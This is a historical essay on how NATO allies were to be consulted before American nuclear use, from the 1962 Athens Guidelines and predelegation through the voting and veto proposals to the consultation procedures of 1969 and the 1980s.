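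The qualifier allowed Washington not to ask its allies. Washington could ignore their answer even without the qualifier, because consultation does not require agreement. The North Atlantic Assembly, a body of legislators from NATO countries, dealt with both freedoms in its *Report of the Special Committee on Nuclear Weapons in the Atlantic Alliance* (1985). *No Annihilation Without Representation*, which quotes the report, calls it American, but the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee only printed it. According to the quoted passage, the qualifier "implies that consultation on nuclear weapons' use is not mandatory", and the chain of command did not require NATO consultation before release.

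An order from the President was valid whether or not he had consulted an ally, and this would have been true without the caveat. A conditional promise still binds when its condition holds, so "if time permits" makes consultation mandatory whenever there is time. Consultation became optional at Athens only because the government that made the promise also decided, without review, whether the condition held. An independent judge of the condition, even a fairly weak one, would have made the promise considerably stronger, even with the same qualifier.

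### Predelegation and electronic locks

The decision to use nuclear weapons might not have been made by a President at all, because predelegation gave commanders authority in advance to use them in defined emergencies. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces the arrangement to an authorisation Eisenhower gave in May 1957. Officials revised the detailed instructions until May 1960. The commanders concerned included Norstad, as head of American forces in Europe, and the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in the Atlantic.

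The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault, nuclear or conventional, on large American forces abroad. Burr points out that the European commander could have begun a nuclear response if Warsaw Pact troops had overwhelmed American units in West Germany by conventional means. His authority lasted only until he could reach the President or a successor. At Athens the allies heard that they could anticipate consultation after a large conventional attack, one of the emergencies these instructions covered. Predelegation was still under discussion by then. The National Security Archive's list of declassified papers on it includes one that Kennedy received in his first weeks in office and others from 1963 and 1964.

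One of the Eisenhower instructions closely resembled the qualifier's wording. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed the commander to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" something that censors have since removed, presumably a decision by the President. But the commander had to identify every possible channel of communication in advance and try them all. He could assume that an enemy had attacked the United States only after he had established by a set procedure that communication was impossible. The allies never obtained a comparable test for the President, who did not have to try and fail to reach Paris before acting without consultation.

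The same order required the commander to respect any agreement with a host government when retaliating from its territory. The parallel order for the bomber force, the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, also referred to such agreements. A government with such an agreement could therefore affect what a commander did even when nobody could reach Washington.

By the late 1960s some allies wanted predelegation themselves. Demolition munitions are most useful early in an invasion, and these governments argued that commanders needed some advance authority to fire them. Rogers reported to Nixon that the United States had refused, on the principle that political leaders should make vital decisions.

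Kennedy had meanwhile tightened physical control of nuclear weapons in Europe. On 22 May 1962, less than three weeks after Athens, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him options for fitting them with permissive action links, the electronic locks that members of Congress had recommended. According to *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (Rizzuto and Kelly, 2018), a crash programme followed in June. A locked weapon does not work without a code, so possession alone would not let an allied crew or an American officer fire it.

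The locks supported the promise to consult in one respect, because they made it more likely that the President, who had made the promise, would himself decide. A commander with advance authority to use a locked weapon could not fire it without the code.

The locks did less to give the allies time. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that studies nuclear policy, argued that the locks and the elaborate system of permissions had certainly made nuclear use slower and less likely. It added that an American committee could deliberate while the alliance was holding its own consultations. That assumes the alliance would be consulting at all. Time spent unlocking a weapon after the President has decided gives the allies no chance to be heard, and a President who expected the delay might have been more inclined to skip consultation. The locks also gave Washington a better way to stop an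 allied unit from firing an American warhead, without giving the allies any way to stop an American unit from doing so.

### Four questions for any promise to consult

A promise to consult can fail at several points, and four questions help to find them:

1. What triggers it? A duty that begins when a commander asks for nuclear weapons gives an ally more time than one that begins when the President has nearly decided.
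2. Who judges the condition? If the government that made the promise also decides whether an exception applies, the exception can be as wide as that government likes.
3. What do the allies know? They need enough information to give a useful opinion, and enough to notice when nobody has asked for it.
4. What effect do their views have? The answer can range from none at all to a veto.

The Athens promise offers the allies little in a surprise missile attack, which triggers only the weakest of its three clauses. The President decides whether time and circumstances permit consultation or, if nobody can reach him, a commander with predelegated authority decides. The allies know little beyond the fact of the attack, and their representatives in Paris are still waiting for instructions. Their views matter only if they influenced the plans beforehand. Washington had told the allies plainly that it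 would not consider consultation in such a case, and *No Annihilation Without Representation* records that they accepted this.

The allies had much more to gain from consultation in a slow conventional defeat. If Soviet divisions entered West Germany and NATO's line gave way over ten days, the consultation the allies could expect would depend on how Washington classified the attack. The promise was firmer for lesser attacks than for large ones, so a limited attack that grew would fall under the weaker clause just as nuclear use came closer.

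In 1969 American officials claimed even more latitude. *No Annihilation Without Representation* reports that they held that even a formal request from SACEUR would not oblige the United States to consult NATO until it had tentatively decided to grant the request. An ally that objected would then have been arguing against a tentative American decision. Yet NATO reports had repeated since 1951 that consultation must come early enough to be effective.

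After ten days of fighting, no President could plausibly claim that he had no time to consult. He could still cite circumstances, perhaps a fear that Moscow would learn of the discussion and strike first. The allies would know how the battle was going because their own soldiers were in it, but they might not know that the American general in command had authority to fire nuclear weapons without the President. Their opinions would reach Washington, but the President could overrule them all. Removing the qualifier would help the allies far more in this war than under missile attack because it would take away his one remaining excuse for not consulting them, though it would still guarantee them only a hearing.

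### Reputation and the need for allied help

An American diplomat might have objected that governments keep many promises no court could enforce, because they will need one another again. President Truman took this view in December 1950, when the British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, asked whether to put a promise of nuclear consultation in writing. According to Jessup and Arneson, the American officials who recorded the exchange, Truman refused because writing down a man's word would not make it any better. He was also protecting his freedom of action. *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation over Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Jones, 2011) finds that the British pressed for a formal agreement between 1950 and 1954, while the Americans were determined to keep the decision to themselves.

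Considerable evidence supports the reply. American leaders knew they needed allied troops and bases. Eisenhower remarked that if the British were to fight as allies, "we cannot expect wholly to disregard their views" on the use of the weapons. According to a U.S. State Department record of their conversation in February 1962, Stikker warned Kennedy that a country such as Canada could refuse to go along with commitments it learned of only afterwards. Rogers told Nixon that if Washington kept resisting consultation procedures, the allies might conclude that it was unwilling to share vital decisions.

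The allies also held Washington to the guidelines when they felt neglected. In 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" with each other if a nuclear conflict threatened. That promise to an adversary had no exception for time or circumstances. The United States had consulted Britain on the text, but not the whole alliance. After the other allies protested, American officials assured them that the agreement did not impair existing obligations, including the Athens Guidelines, according to *No Annihilation Without Representation*. Their decision to cite the guidelines suggests that they did not think them worthless.

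This would have restrained a President more in some wars than in others. Eisenhower's remark about the British applied to a war that broke out in "normal fashion". After a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor, he said, the United States would have to act at once. Allies had the most leverage when the President needed a host country's help to carry out the strike, and little when he could use a submarine or a bomber based in America. West Germany could hardly have punished Washington by withdrawing its divisions while a Soviet army was advancing through its towns. A damaged reputation hurts a government only in its later dealings, and there might have been few of those after a nuclear exchange.

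The qualifier weakened this informal pressure too. Allies can punish a broken promise only if they can tell it was broken, and a President who cited "circumstances" could always claim that he had kept his word.

Predelegation offers a rough test of whether fear of allied anger led Washington to consult. In June 1958, as Burr relates, Dulles warned Eisenhower that the predelegation instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which would then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by letting only six or seven top commanders read the instructions and making them certify that they had shown them to nobody else. This is a single case from before the Athens promise, but here the fear of allied anger led to tighter secrecy rather than consultation. The existence of the instructions did not become public until the early 1980s.

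## Why voting and veto schemes were rejected

Between 1958 and 1963, a French president, a Dutch diplomat, a retired SACEUR and a Princeton strategist each proposed giving some allies a share in the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of their schemes would have let an ally stop the United States from firing, while others would have let the allies order a strike that the United States opposed. Washington wanted neither, but its best-known argument, that a veto weakens deterrence, applies only to schemes in which one government can block a strike.

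### De Gaulle's three powers

In July 1958 American and British troops landed in Lebanon and Jordan, and soon afterwards a crisis broke out in the Formosa Strait, between Taiwan and mainland China. France had little influence over either event, though a wider war could have reached it. In *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower*, de Gaulle (1958) proposed that the United States, Britain and France set up an organisation to take common decisions on world security. It would also draw up strategic plans, including plans for nuclear weapons, and carry them out if necessary. He made any further development of France's role in NATO conditional on this.

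De Gaulle did not explain at first what would happen if France, Britain and the United States disagreed. In his October 1959 *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*, he wrote that France might come to an arrangement on storing American nuclear weapons once all three accepted that the West could launch an atomic war anywhere in the world only by their joint decision. A year later he said publicly that the free world should drop no atomic bomb unless France had accepted it. Goodman (1967), in *de Gaulle's NATO policy in perspective*, concludes that de Gaulle wanted a veto over the American and British arsenals, which seems the only plausible reading of his statements.

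De Gaulle reasonably complained to Eisenhower in September 1959 that a nuclear war could crush France before it had expressed any view, according to a U.S. State Department record of their talk. Eisenhower replied that the United States would never start a nuclear war without consultation, except in defence against complete surprise. He also offered equipment for instant communication, which Macmillan already had. Eisenhower's promise, much like the one later made at Athens, had an exception for emergencies, and de Gaulle wanted more.

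Dillon had already admitted in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* that Washington was "unwilling or unable" to meet the French requests in full. Kohler gave Rusk the reasons in January 1961 in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*. He argued that the United States could not let France veto its use of nuclear weapons, and that a three-power arrangement ignored the recovery of Germany and Italy and the importance of the smaller members. He suspected that the French still believed Britain had such a veto worldwide.

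Eisenhower had made a similar point to de Gaulle in October 1958, arguing that the other allies must not get the impression that basic decisions affecting their vital interests were being made without them. That impression would already have been accurate about nuclear weapons, but a formal directorate would have made the exclusion public and permanent. German foreign ministry officials told Goodman how much they resented the idea of two classes of member.

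Senior officers from the same three countries already formed NATO's Standing Group, which was meant to act as the executive arm of the alliance's military committee. Their governments sent them conflicting instructions, so they often could not agree on any advice. Stikker, whom Goodman quotes, called the group a "glaring example" of why a triumvirate does not work in NATO.

### Stikker's weighted votes

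Stikker wanted a rule that would let NATO decide quickly and prevent a small minority from blocking a decision. In March 1960, before he became Secretary General, he suggested two options. The Council could delegate its responsibility to a restricted group of countries, a kind of executive committee, though he expected this to raise serious difficulties. Or it could decide by a simple majority of weighted votes, with at least four members in favour.

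When Stikker circulated these ideas in October 1961, he was openly sceptical of letting a very small group decide. He thought a proposal for three deciding members would bring protests and then demands for four, five or more. He asked how the excluded countries could accept a decision that might lead to the extinction of their whole population. Weighted voting would at least include every member. Four powers, not always the same four, might carry a decision alone. If the major members disagreed, one or two of them could form a majority with several smaller ones.

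He did not specify the weights. If the five largest members had four votes each and the other ten had one each, a majority would be sixteen of the thirty votes. Any four large members could then decide alone, and any two could decide with eight small ones. Either coalition could outvote the United States, whether it wanted to fire or to hold back.

Stikker told Kennedy in February 1962 that Adenauer had at one time accepted weighted voting. But *No Annihilation Without Representation* concludes that neither of Stikker's options was acceptable to the United States. Washington did not need to refuse outright, because Stikker did not expect the allies to agree on either.

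After Kennedy offered NATO the Polaris submarines, an Italian diplomat proposed that a majority of the countries with nuclear responsibilities should decide on the use of certain strategic forces, provided that the United States voted with the majority. This would have preserved the American veto and required other governments' votes as well. Hughes (1963), in *Evidence of Satisfaction or Dissatisfaction in European NATO Countries*, a survey by the State Department's intelligence bureau, could not establish why Italy had made the proposal.

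### Norstad and Knorr

Soon after retiring as SACEUR, Norstad proposed letting a small group act for the whole alliance. Norstad (1963), in *Address given by General Norstad to the Atlantic Council*, told an American audience that all fifteen members should write the rules for nuclear use in advance, and that a smaller body should apply them in an emergency. In the simplest version, this body consisted of the United States, Britain and France, with NATO's Secretary General in the chair. He also considered giving West Germany some status in the group, or adding two members by rotation.

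Norstad still wanted to consult the full Council "if time allows", but in the most urgent cases the small group would act first, deciding by majority vote if its members could not agree. A country in the minority could withhold its own forces but not the weapons it had already made available to other members' forces.

Britain and France could therefore have outvoted the United States two to one and sent German or Italian units into action with American warheads. But Norstad wanted the country that supplied a warhead to keep physical custody of it, so American soldiers would still have been guarding those warheads. The decision could not have been carried out unless they handed the warheads over against the President's wishes.

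Three weeks later, the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed a voting formula for a planned NATO force of medium-range missiles. As *No Annihilation Without Representation* describes it, all fifteen members would decide by consensus in peacetime, but in war five of them would decide by majority. The United States and Britain, the two nuclear powers in the scheme, could be outvoted three to two on a strike they both opposed. A Soviet leader could then no longer count on American hesitation to prevent a nuclear reply. But according to the article, the scheme was scarcely credible because the President would have had to accept that three governments without nuclear arsenals could take his country into a nuclear war.

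### The deterrence argument against a veto

The argument against giving each ally a veto was that nuclear use would become less likely if more governments had to consent. The Soviet Union would know this and have less reason to fear a nuclear reply, which would make an attack more likely.

When every government must agree, requiring more consents makes nuclear use less likely, because each added government can stop a strike that the others want. An added government might also persuade a hesitant President to fire, but it could do that through consultation, without a veto. A veto also gives an enemy more governments to threaten. To block a strike, Moscow would only need to frighten the most nervous of the fifteen allied governments, or cut that government's ambassador off from his capital. American officials raised this danger of paralysis again after Canadian and British representatives suggested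 a Council veto in 1968.

Moscow would not necessarily have known about a veto. The American defence paper of 1958 warned against making it *appear* that the Council or a single ally had one, and a secret veto would not have weakened deterrence until Moscow learned of it. But fifteen governments would have had to keep the secret, and a veto that nobody could mention would have done little to calm European voters.

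The argument's weakest step is the inference that a less likely nuclear reply makes an attack more likely. Nuclear war is so destructive that even a one-in-five chance of it might deter a full-scale invasion. The threat would probably deter less in a limited clash, where Soviet leaders might already doubt that anyone would use nuclear weapons over a small piece of territory. The argument is therefore most persuasive for lesser attacks, on which the allies obtained their firmest promise of consultation at Athens.

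### A worked example

Suppose that each of fifteen governments would approve nuclear use in some emergency with probability 0.9, and that each decides independently. The probability that all fifteen approve is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, so the alliance would fail to agree almost four times in five. For de Gaulle's three powers, the probability that all approve is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

Majority voting works differently. If five governments each approve with probability 0.6, the probability that at least three approve is

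10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If five governments decide independently and each approves with a probability of 0.6, a majority approves with a probability of about 0.68, which is higher than the 0.6 for one government deciding alone. If each approves with a probability of only 0.3, the majority approves with a probability of about 0.16. A majority vote thus makes the outcome the members already lean toward more likely. If most of Knorr's five states were inclined to fire, their committee would have posed a slightly more reliable threat than a single President with the same inclination. Requiring the United States to be in the majority, as Italy proposed, would reduce the 0.68 to about 0.49.

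In practice, the governments' decisions would be correlated, because they would all read the same reports from SACEUR and some would wait to see what Washington did. Suppose that half of all emergencies are so desperate that each government approves with probability 0.99, while in the other half the figure is 0.81. Each government's average probability of approval is still 0.9, but the probability of unanimity rises to about 0.45. If all fifteen always voted alike, the probability of unanimity would be 0.9.

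Conflicting interests could make unanimity less likely. A government whose towns lay near the targets might refuse when its neighbour most wanted a strike. If different governments refused in different emergencies, the alliance might never be unanimous, even if each government approved nine times in ten. A refusal might also be temporary. If a government said no on Monday and yes on Wednesday, after the front had moved, its veto would have delayed NATO by two days.

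### What the Europeans stood to gain and lose

*No Annihilation Without Representation* describes a veto as both good and bad for European governments. A government with a veto could block NATO nuclear strikes on its own territory, or strikes elsewhere that would bring Soviet retaliation on its cities. But if every member had one, another ally could block the nuclear strike on which that government's survival depended. The United States could also use its veto to stop the weapons from being used in Europe's defence.

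West Germany had particular reason to worry about delay. The longer NATO waited to use nuclear weapons, the deeper the fighting might move into Germany, and the more of the German interior those weapons would destroy. Bonn wanted influence over the decision, but it also wanted the decision made quickly. Its officials recognised that deterrence would be less credible if several allies had a finger on the "safety catch", which was an argument for leaving the decision in Washington.

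Hughes found that German politicians did not follow a consistent line. Shortly before a trip to the United States in November 1961, Adenauer reportedly said that NATO should be able to order the use of atomic weapons without the President's authorisation. He argued that everyone's fate might depend on a decision within an hour and that the President might be out of reach. In May 1963 his defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, accepted an initial American veto over the planned multilateral missile force but wanted majority decisions to replace it later. He thought France would never join a force that one state could block. That month, Adenauer's confidant Heinrich Krone told Kennedy that the United States had 97% of the alliance's power and must therefore bear ultimate responsibility.

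Adenauer and von Hassel were trying to get around an American refusal to fire, not to gain a German right to refuse. Denmark and Norway wanted no share in control of the weapons. A unanimity rule would have given them that power and responsibility, and Danish officials already feared that voters would press them to say no. Under majority voting, NATO could have gone ahead without Danish approval, but Denmark would still have taken part in the decision.

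Most of the other allies in the survey were not demanding a vote either. Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Greece were relatively satisfied with existing arrangements. When they supported sharing control, it was often to hold the alliance together or to keep West Germany from seeking its own weapons. Their relative satisfaction helps explain why Washington never faced a united allied demand for any of these schemes. The evidence comes from officials' statements, many made to American diplomats, so it may understate the allies' discontent.

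### Why Washington would not be outvoted

Majority voting could have made nuclear use more likely, so the deterrence argument does not explain why the United States objected to it. A majority could have committed the United States to a war in which Soviet missiles would hit American cities. Kohler's legal argument of February 1962 was weaker. He argued that only the President could release the weapons, though the law did prevent Washington from simply giving the warheads to a NATO committee.

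According to the U.S. State Department record, Kohler also said that offering to give up the veto could cast doubt on American resolve. He presumably meant that the offer would look like an admission that the President might refuse to authorize a strike, even though allies would have more reason to expect one if Washington could not block it. Finletter, at the same meeting, was more open to change. He suggested that Washington might take the initiative and have the law amended, because a force owned by several allies implied shared control and almost any formula they would accept might exceed the law. Kennedy did not take up the suggestion.

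American strategy gave Washington a further reason to keep control. *Implications for NATO of U.S. Controlled Nuclear Response*, a seminar by Hoag (1963), an economist at the research organisation RAND, described how the United States might attack military targets first, spare Soviet cities and hold back weapons to bargain with. Planners might then have only minutes or hours to assign new targets to the reserve weapons. Coordination would be easier if one political authority controlled most of them from American territory, but to Europeans this looked like nuclear withdrawal.

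Hoag thought that if Washington ever gave up its veto over a multilateral force, it would most likely do so when the force was assigned military targets in the opening strike. That role would fit any American plan, but it would leave allied governments less time to consult and vote than a role in a later wave.

The Greek prime minister, Konstantinos Karamanlis, doubted a vote would change much. In 1963 he told American diplomats that he would prefer a statement that American nuclear power stood behind all NATO territory. Failing that, he favoured majority voting, because he was sure American influence would always put the United States in the majority. Hughes reported that Karamanlis considered the question theoretical, since one country would make the decisions in practice, and that Greece could accept this.

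## How a request for nuclear use was meant to reach the allies

Even if one country would decide in practice, as Karamanlis believed, the other governments still had to learn that a decision was coming and get their opinions to Washington in time. On 2 July 1962, eight weeks after Athens, General Maxwell Taylor sent Kennedy the conclusions of a staff study on the transfer, release and use of American nuclear weapons. One conclusion, given in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* (1962), was that the exact procedures for reaching a Council decision on nuclear use "have never been officially defined".

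Major William Y. Smith, a member of Taylor's staff, prepared the study. Taylor thought it conscientious but warned that it had "no official validity". He suggested that Rusk and McNamara take up the points if Kennedy wanted them settled formally. *No Annihilation Without Representation* describes Taylor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time, but the JFK Library's *Staff memoranda* (1962) lists him as Military Representative to the President. The admission therefore came from a White House adviser passing on a major's research and was not a formal position of the American military.

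### Release and use

Smith distinguished the release of nuclear weapons from their use. The President released weapons by making them available to the American commander in Europe. Using them required a further order from the same officer, acting as SACEUR on the authority of the Council or of the member governments. The President could release weapons even in peacetime while withholding the decision to use them. Smith expected a selective strike in a fight over Berlin to follow the same sequence of release and then a separate order for use.

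On this account, the allies would have had their own decision to make after the President made his, which is more than the Athens Guidelines promised them. But Smith had just found that nobody had laid down how the Council would decide. Allies who gave their opinions between release and use would also have done so after Washington had largely committed itself, and too late if commanders treated release as permission to fire.

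A Defense Department paper of 6 July, quoted in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, called the process "obscure" and referred to SACEUR receiving his authority from "unspecified NATO authorities". Some American officials liked the flexibility this gave them, but European governments and senior NATO officers wanted a clear chain of command.

Neither Norstad nor his successor as SACEUR, Lyman Lemnitzer, had an agreed procedure for sending a request for nuclear use to the allies. Norstad believed that once the President had released the weapons to him, the Council would decide. But its ambassadors would have had to ask their capitals for instructions, and no rule settled whether a majority was enough. Norstad later hinted that he would have spoken directly to the countries concerned instead. During Fallex 66, a NATO exercise in 1966, someone asked Lemnitzer what he did with requests for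 selective release. He said he put them on the Secretary General's desk and the Secretary General took them from there. Without an agreed rule on where to send it, a request could have gone astray at the first step.

### "Special weight"

NATO's new strategy made this gap harder to ignore. In December 1967 the allies adopted flexible response, under which NATO would try to stop an attack with conventional forces and, if they failed, escalate deliberately. Nuclear use might begin with a demonstration or a few strikes on military targets, at sea, in the Warsaw Pact countries other than the Soviet Union, or on NATO's own territory. Someone would have to choose those targets, some of which could be in West Germany.

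In April 1967 Bonn told its allies that host countries should have a "special influence" on nuclear decisions. A year later, at a meeting of the Nuclear Planning Group in The Hague, ministers agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975), a set of background papers for Congress, reprints the definition of those countries: the country on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapons, the countries that provided the warheads, and the countries that provided or manned the means of delivery.

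West Germany could qualify for special weight both as a battlefield and as the owner of aircraft and missiles. The United States also qualified because it supplied most of the warheads, although it was the government receiving the advice. Being downwind of an explosion, or having cities that might suffer the Soviet reply, did not qualify a country. No one defined how much extra weight "special" meant, and a President could have considered the German view seriously and at length and still acted against it.

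Norstad had offered Norway something similar before. In 1960 Norway asked for a rule that no allied atomic weapon could strike targets on its territory or in its waters without its government's approval. Norstad replied that a NATO commander would obtain the prior approval of national authorities "to the maximum practicable extent". For Norway, the promise of special weight was arguably weaker than Norstad's answer because it did not mention approval, but it applied to every ally and their governments had agreed to it.

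### The questionnaire of 1968

In the summer of 1968 NATO's staff sent the member governments a questionnaire at the request of Manlio Brosio, the Secretary General. The staff asked who would make the ultimate decision on nuclear use, and whether a commander or only a government could start consultations on a selective strike. They also asked what the Council, the Military Committee and the commanders should each do, and whether the nuclear power would report its conclusion to the others. The most ambitious question was whether consultation should aim at a "convergency of judgment" on the timing, place, type and number of weapons. If the allies had agreed on all four points, they would have come close to making the decision themselves.

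The Netherlands and Italy, among others, saw a chance to gain a larger voice. In his January 1969 survey for Nixon, Rogers wrote that most members of the Nuclear Planning Group wanted more certainty that small countries would be heard on decisions affecting them, and something concrete to show their parliaments and voters. He also saw a bureaucratic motive, since a detailed procedure would guarantee roles for the ambassadors, the Secretary General, the Military Committee and the commanders.

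Ambassadors from the Group's member countries discussed the answers to the questionnaire, which the United States had deliberately not completed, on 17 December 1968. All except the American agreed that governments should be able to comment on any proposed use of nuclear weapons. They wanted commanders and governments to bring their requests to the Council or the Defence Planning Committee, and the Secretary General to pass the outcome to the nuclear powers. They did not ask for unanimity, and they left the final decision to the country that owned the weapon.

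Canadian and British representatives suggested going further and letting the Council or the Defence Planning Committee veto the use of the weapons even after the President had released them. Smith had expected a similar sequence in 1962, with SACEUR needing authority from the Council or the governments after release. An American position paper of April 1969 argued that such a veto would seriously undermine deterrence. It said that NATO would be unable to act if communications broke down or the Council could not meet, and that an enemy must not be allowed to think that destroying one channel of consultation could "slow up or paralyze" the decision.

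This was a sound objection to a rule that nobody could fire until the Council had decided. A time limit would have addressed it, for instance by treating several hours of silence from the Council as consent. But a Council that was able to meet could still have vetoed nuclear use, and Washington did not want that either.

Brosio wanted less than a veto for the allies. He told Laird in February 1969 that there should be "a plausible way fixed ahead of time" for every country, especially the smallest, to be heard in a crisis. Besides warning about paralysis, Laird replied that the constraints and preconditions in such procedures might lead Moscow to doubt that NATO could respond, and perhaps tempt it to test NATO.

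Laird's argument is strong against preconditions, such as a rule that the President must wait for every ally's reply, but weak against a distribution list, because copying SACEUR's request to the allied capitals need not have delayed the President. Without a list, staff officers would have had to work out in the middle of a war who should receive the request, which could easily have taken longer than following a procedure. *No Annihilation Without Representation* concludes that NATO's leaders, by avoiding strict procedures, put political cohesion in peacetime first and accepted the risk of chaos in war.

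Some of the flexibility that Washington wanted had little to do with speed and could have left allies unable to object to a proposed strike. In 1969, American officials discussed arrangements in which SACEUR could make informal requests to Washington, or hold talks with Washington before any request, without some or all of the allies knowing that he was considering nuclear weapons.

Washington made some concessions that year. Rogers told Nixon that Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, thought further delay could turn procedures into "a fairly major political issue" by the end of May, and that accepting some general principles might calm things for a while. In July Nixon approved a change in the American position on how to request the release of nuclear weapons. The White House's *Your Memorandum on NATO Consultation for Release of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a note to Laird, allowed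 smaller changes to win over the other members and advised against "peremptory rejection" of further discussion.

### The procedure adopted in 1969

The Nuclear Planning Group produced general guidelines on consultation at a meeting in the United States in November 1969, and the Defence Planning Committee adopted them soon afterwards. The NATO communiqué announcing this did not describe the procedure, but it shows that general guidelines existed seventeen years before the alliance completed its political guidelines for using nuclear weapons in 1986. Kamp dates the consultation procedures to that later year.

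A Senate staff report of December 1973, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted with the censors' deletions, sets out the steps:

1. A member government or a major NATO commander requests the use of nuclear weapons, or a nuclear power raises the possibility itself.
2. The request or proposal goes immediately to the NATO governments and to the Defence Planning Committee.
3. The governments give their views, normally in the Committee, on the aims of the proposed strike, the method, and the possible consequences of firing or of not firing.
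4. These views go to the nuclear power, with special weight for the countries most affected.
5. The nuclear power decides, and tells the allied governments, the Council and the commanders.

Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told a Senate hearing in April 1974 that governments could also send their views directly from capital to capital. This partly answered the American worry about relying on a single channel, because allies could still reach Washington if an attack cut off NATO's headquarters.

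The word "immediately" in the second step was a gain for the allies. Under the American position of that May, Washington could have tentatively granted a request before consulting NATO. Now the allies would receive the request at once, presumably while the President was still deciding. But the steps did not clearly cover informal conversations between SACEUR and Washington, which were among the arrangements American officials had been considering. Consultation could still start late if SACEUR and the President settled the matter before anyone wrote a request.

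The procedure did not require the allies to reach a common view, as Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, told them in May 1974. *No Annihilation Without Representation* calls him Secretary of Defense, but Schlesinger held that post.

Lack of time remained an exception to the promise to consult, but the sources differ on how widely it applied. The Pentagon memorandum of May 1969 quotes the Athens clause on lesser attacks without mentioning time. Rogers, however, summarising the guidelines for Nixon in January of that year, put "if time permits" directly before the promise of prior consultation in the Council. His wording supports the view that the exception also covered lesser attacks, at least as the State Department understood it.

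The Congressional Research Service also gave the need for surprise as an example of a circumstance that could excuse a President from consulting. This exception is broad, since a commander will nearly always prefer to surprise the enemy. American officials estimated for the Senate staff how long the whole procedure would take, but censors removed the figure, so the public could not judge whether a battle was likely to allow that much time.

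The last step still depended on the difference between releasing a weapon and using it. According to the Senate report, SACEUR could not use nuclear weapons without consultation with the governments and the Defence Planning Committee, but no NATO body could order him to use them. The President could only release a weapon to SACEUR as an allied commander, which was not an order to fire. SACEUR would treat the release as a valid expression of NATO's collective will and then use his own discretion. In Smith's account of 1962, the Council or the governments were to direct the use of a weapon after its release, but by 1973 that decision belonged to SACEUR, an American general.

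The President could also avoid the second decision, because the general who served as SACEUR was also the commander of American forces in Europe and had to obey him in that role. The consultation rule applied to the general only as SACEUR, so a President who was short of time could give him the order as American commander instead.

### From early notification to the President's answer

By the early 1980s commanders were planning to alert governments well before they asked for permission to use nuclear weapons. General Bernard Rogers, then SACEUR, explained the procedure to a Senate committee in 1982. He would first send an early notification to "get the political authorities thinking in terms of giving this permission", then a warning that a request was on its way, and finally the request itself. He would send the request simultaneously to the political authorities at NATO headquarters, the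 defence ministers of all member countries and the two nuclear powers.

The early messages were the most useful part of this arrangement for the smaller allies. A cabinet that heard nothing until the request arrived might have needed most of the available time to meet and instruct its ambassador. With a day's notice, it could have had its answer ready. But General Rogers's wording suggests that he saw the messages as a way to prepare governments to agree. The request would also reach everyone at the same moment, so the President could begin to decide while allied ministers were still reading it.

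Robert Armstrong, a senior British official, explained the same procedure to Margaret Thatcher in June 1983. *No Annihilation Without Representation* quotes his account, in which a commander's request would go to all the member governments and to the Council, and their views would go to the United States and Britain "if time permitted". The time condition applied only to the allies' replies, so even in a rush every ally should have learned that SACEUR had asked to use nuclear weapons, though its reply might never have reached Washington.

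Thatcher's talks with the President and the West German Chancellor would have taken place at the same time as the Council's. Britain and West Germany had separate agreements on consultation, so their leaders could have argued their case by telephone while the ambassadors were still waiting for instructions. Belgium or Denmark would have relied mainly on the Council, and the President might have decided before its summary arrived.

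Two years later, the North Atlantic Assembly's report described a slightly different route. The request would reach governments through the Council or the Defence Planning Committee, whereas Armstrong and General Rogers had described it as also going to governments directly. According to the report, the chain of command did not require consultation at all. The difference in routes hardly matters in peacetime, but with NATO's headquarters out of action, it could have determined whether the allies heard of the request at all.

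Governments would also have depended heavily on SACEUR for information. From the late 1960s, NATO's Military Committee, made up of the members' senior officers, sought a role in nuclear consultation. The allies let it give general advice, provided that each officer presented his own country's position and the committee did not offer a collective one. In 1974 they reaffirmed that the major commanders had the main responsibility for military advice on nuclear use, so SACEUR would have been the chief adviser on his own request.

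One participant in the 1968 exercise, Fallex 68, noticed staff officers taking pains to write requests that made the military situation look desperate enough that their leaders would approve them. The officers may simply have been learning to put a case clearly, but a minister in Copenhagen or The Hague would have had little time and few ways to check their description of a battle several hundred miles away.

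### What Moscow would learn

Under NATO's 1969 guidelines, the first use of nuclear weapons was mainly a signal of resolve, so the allies also had to consider what to tell the enemy. They began studying this in 1974. A message sent before NATO decided on nuclear use would amount to an ultimatum. It might end the war without a nuclear strike, but it might also provoke the Soviet Union into striking first. If NATO waited until after the decision, the message could only explain that the coming attack was limited.

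The allies also disagreed about whether to publish the warning. A public message might show the world that NATO was acting as a last resort, but it could set off protests at home and make it harder for Soviet leaders to back down without humiliation. A secret message could go through diplomats or over a nuclear power's hotline to Moscow. The United States held that the nuclear power must make the final decision on a warning too. Notes on a large exercise in March 1983 recorded that NATO still had no formal procedure for such messages. No agreed rule would therefore have stopped an American President from contacting Moscow about a strike before the Council had finished discussing it.

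Soviet intelligence was watching for these consultations by February 1983, when KGB headquarters sent its London station instructions for detecting preparations for a NATO nuclear attack. Headquarters explained that consultations would begin after the Defence Planning Committee received a notification from a nuclear power, or a request from a commander or another member, and that the nuclear powers would take the allies' views into account before making their own final decision. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, the Soviet leaders were badly wrong to expect NATO to start a war but understood the procedure fairly well.

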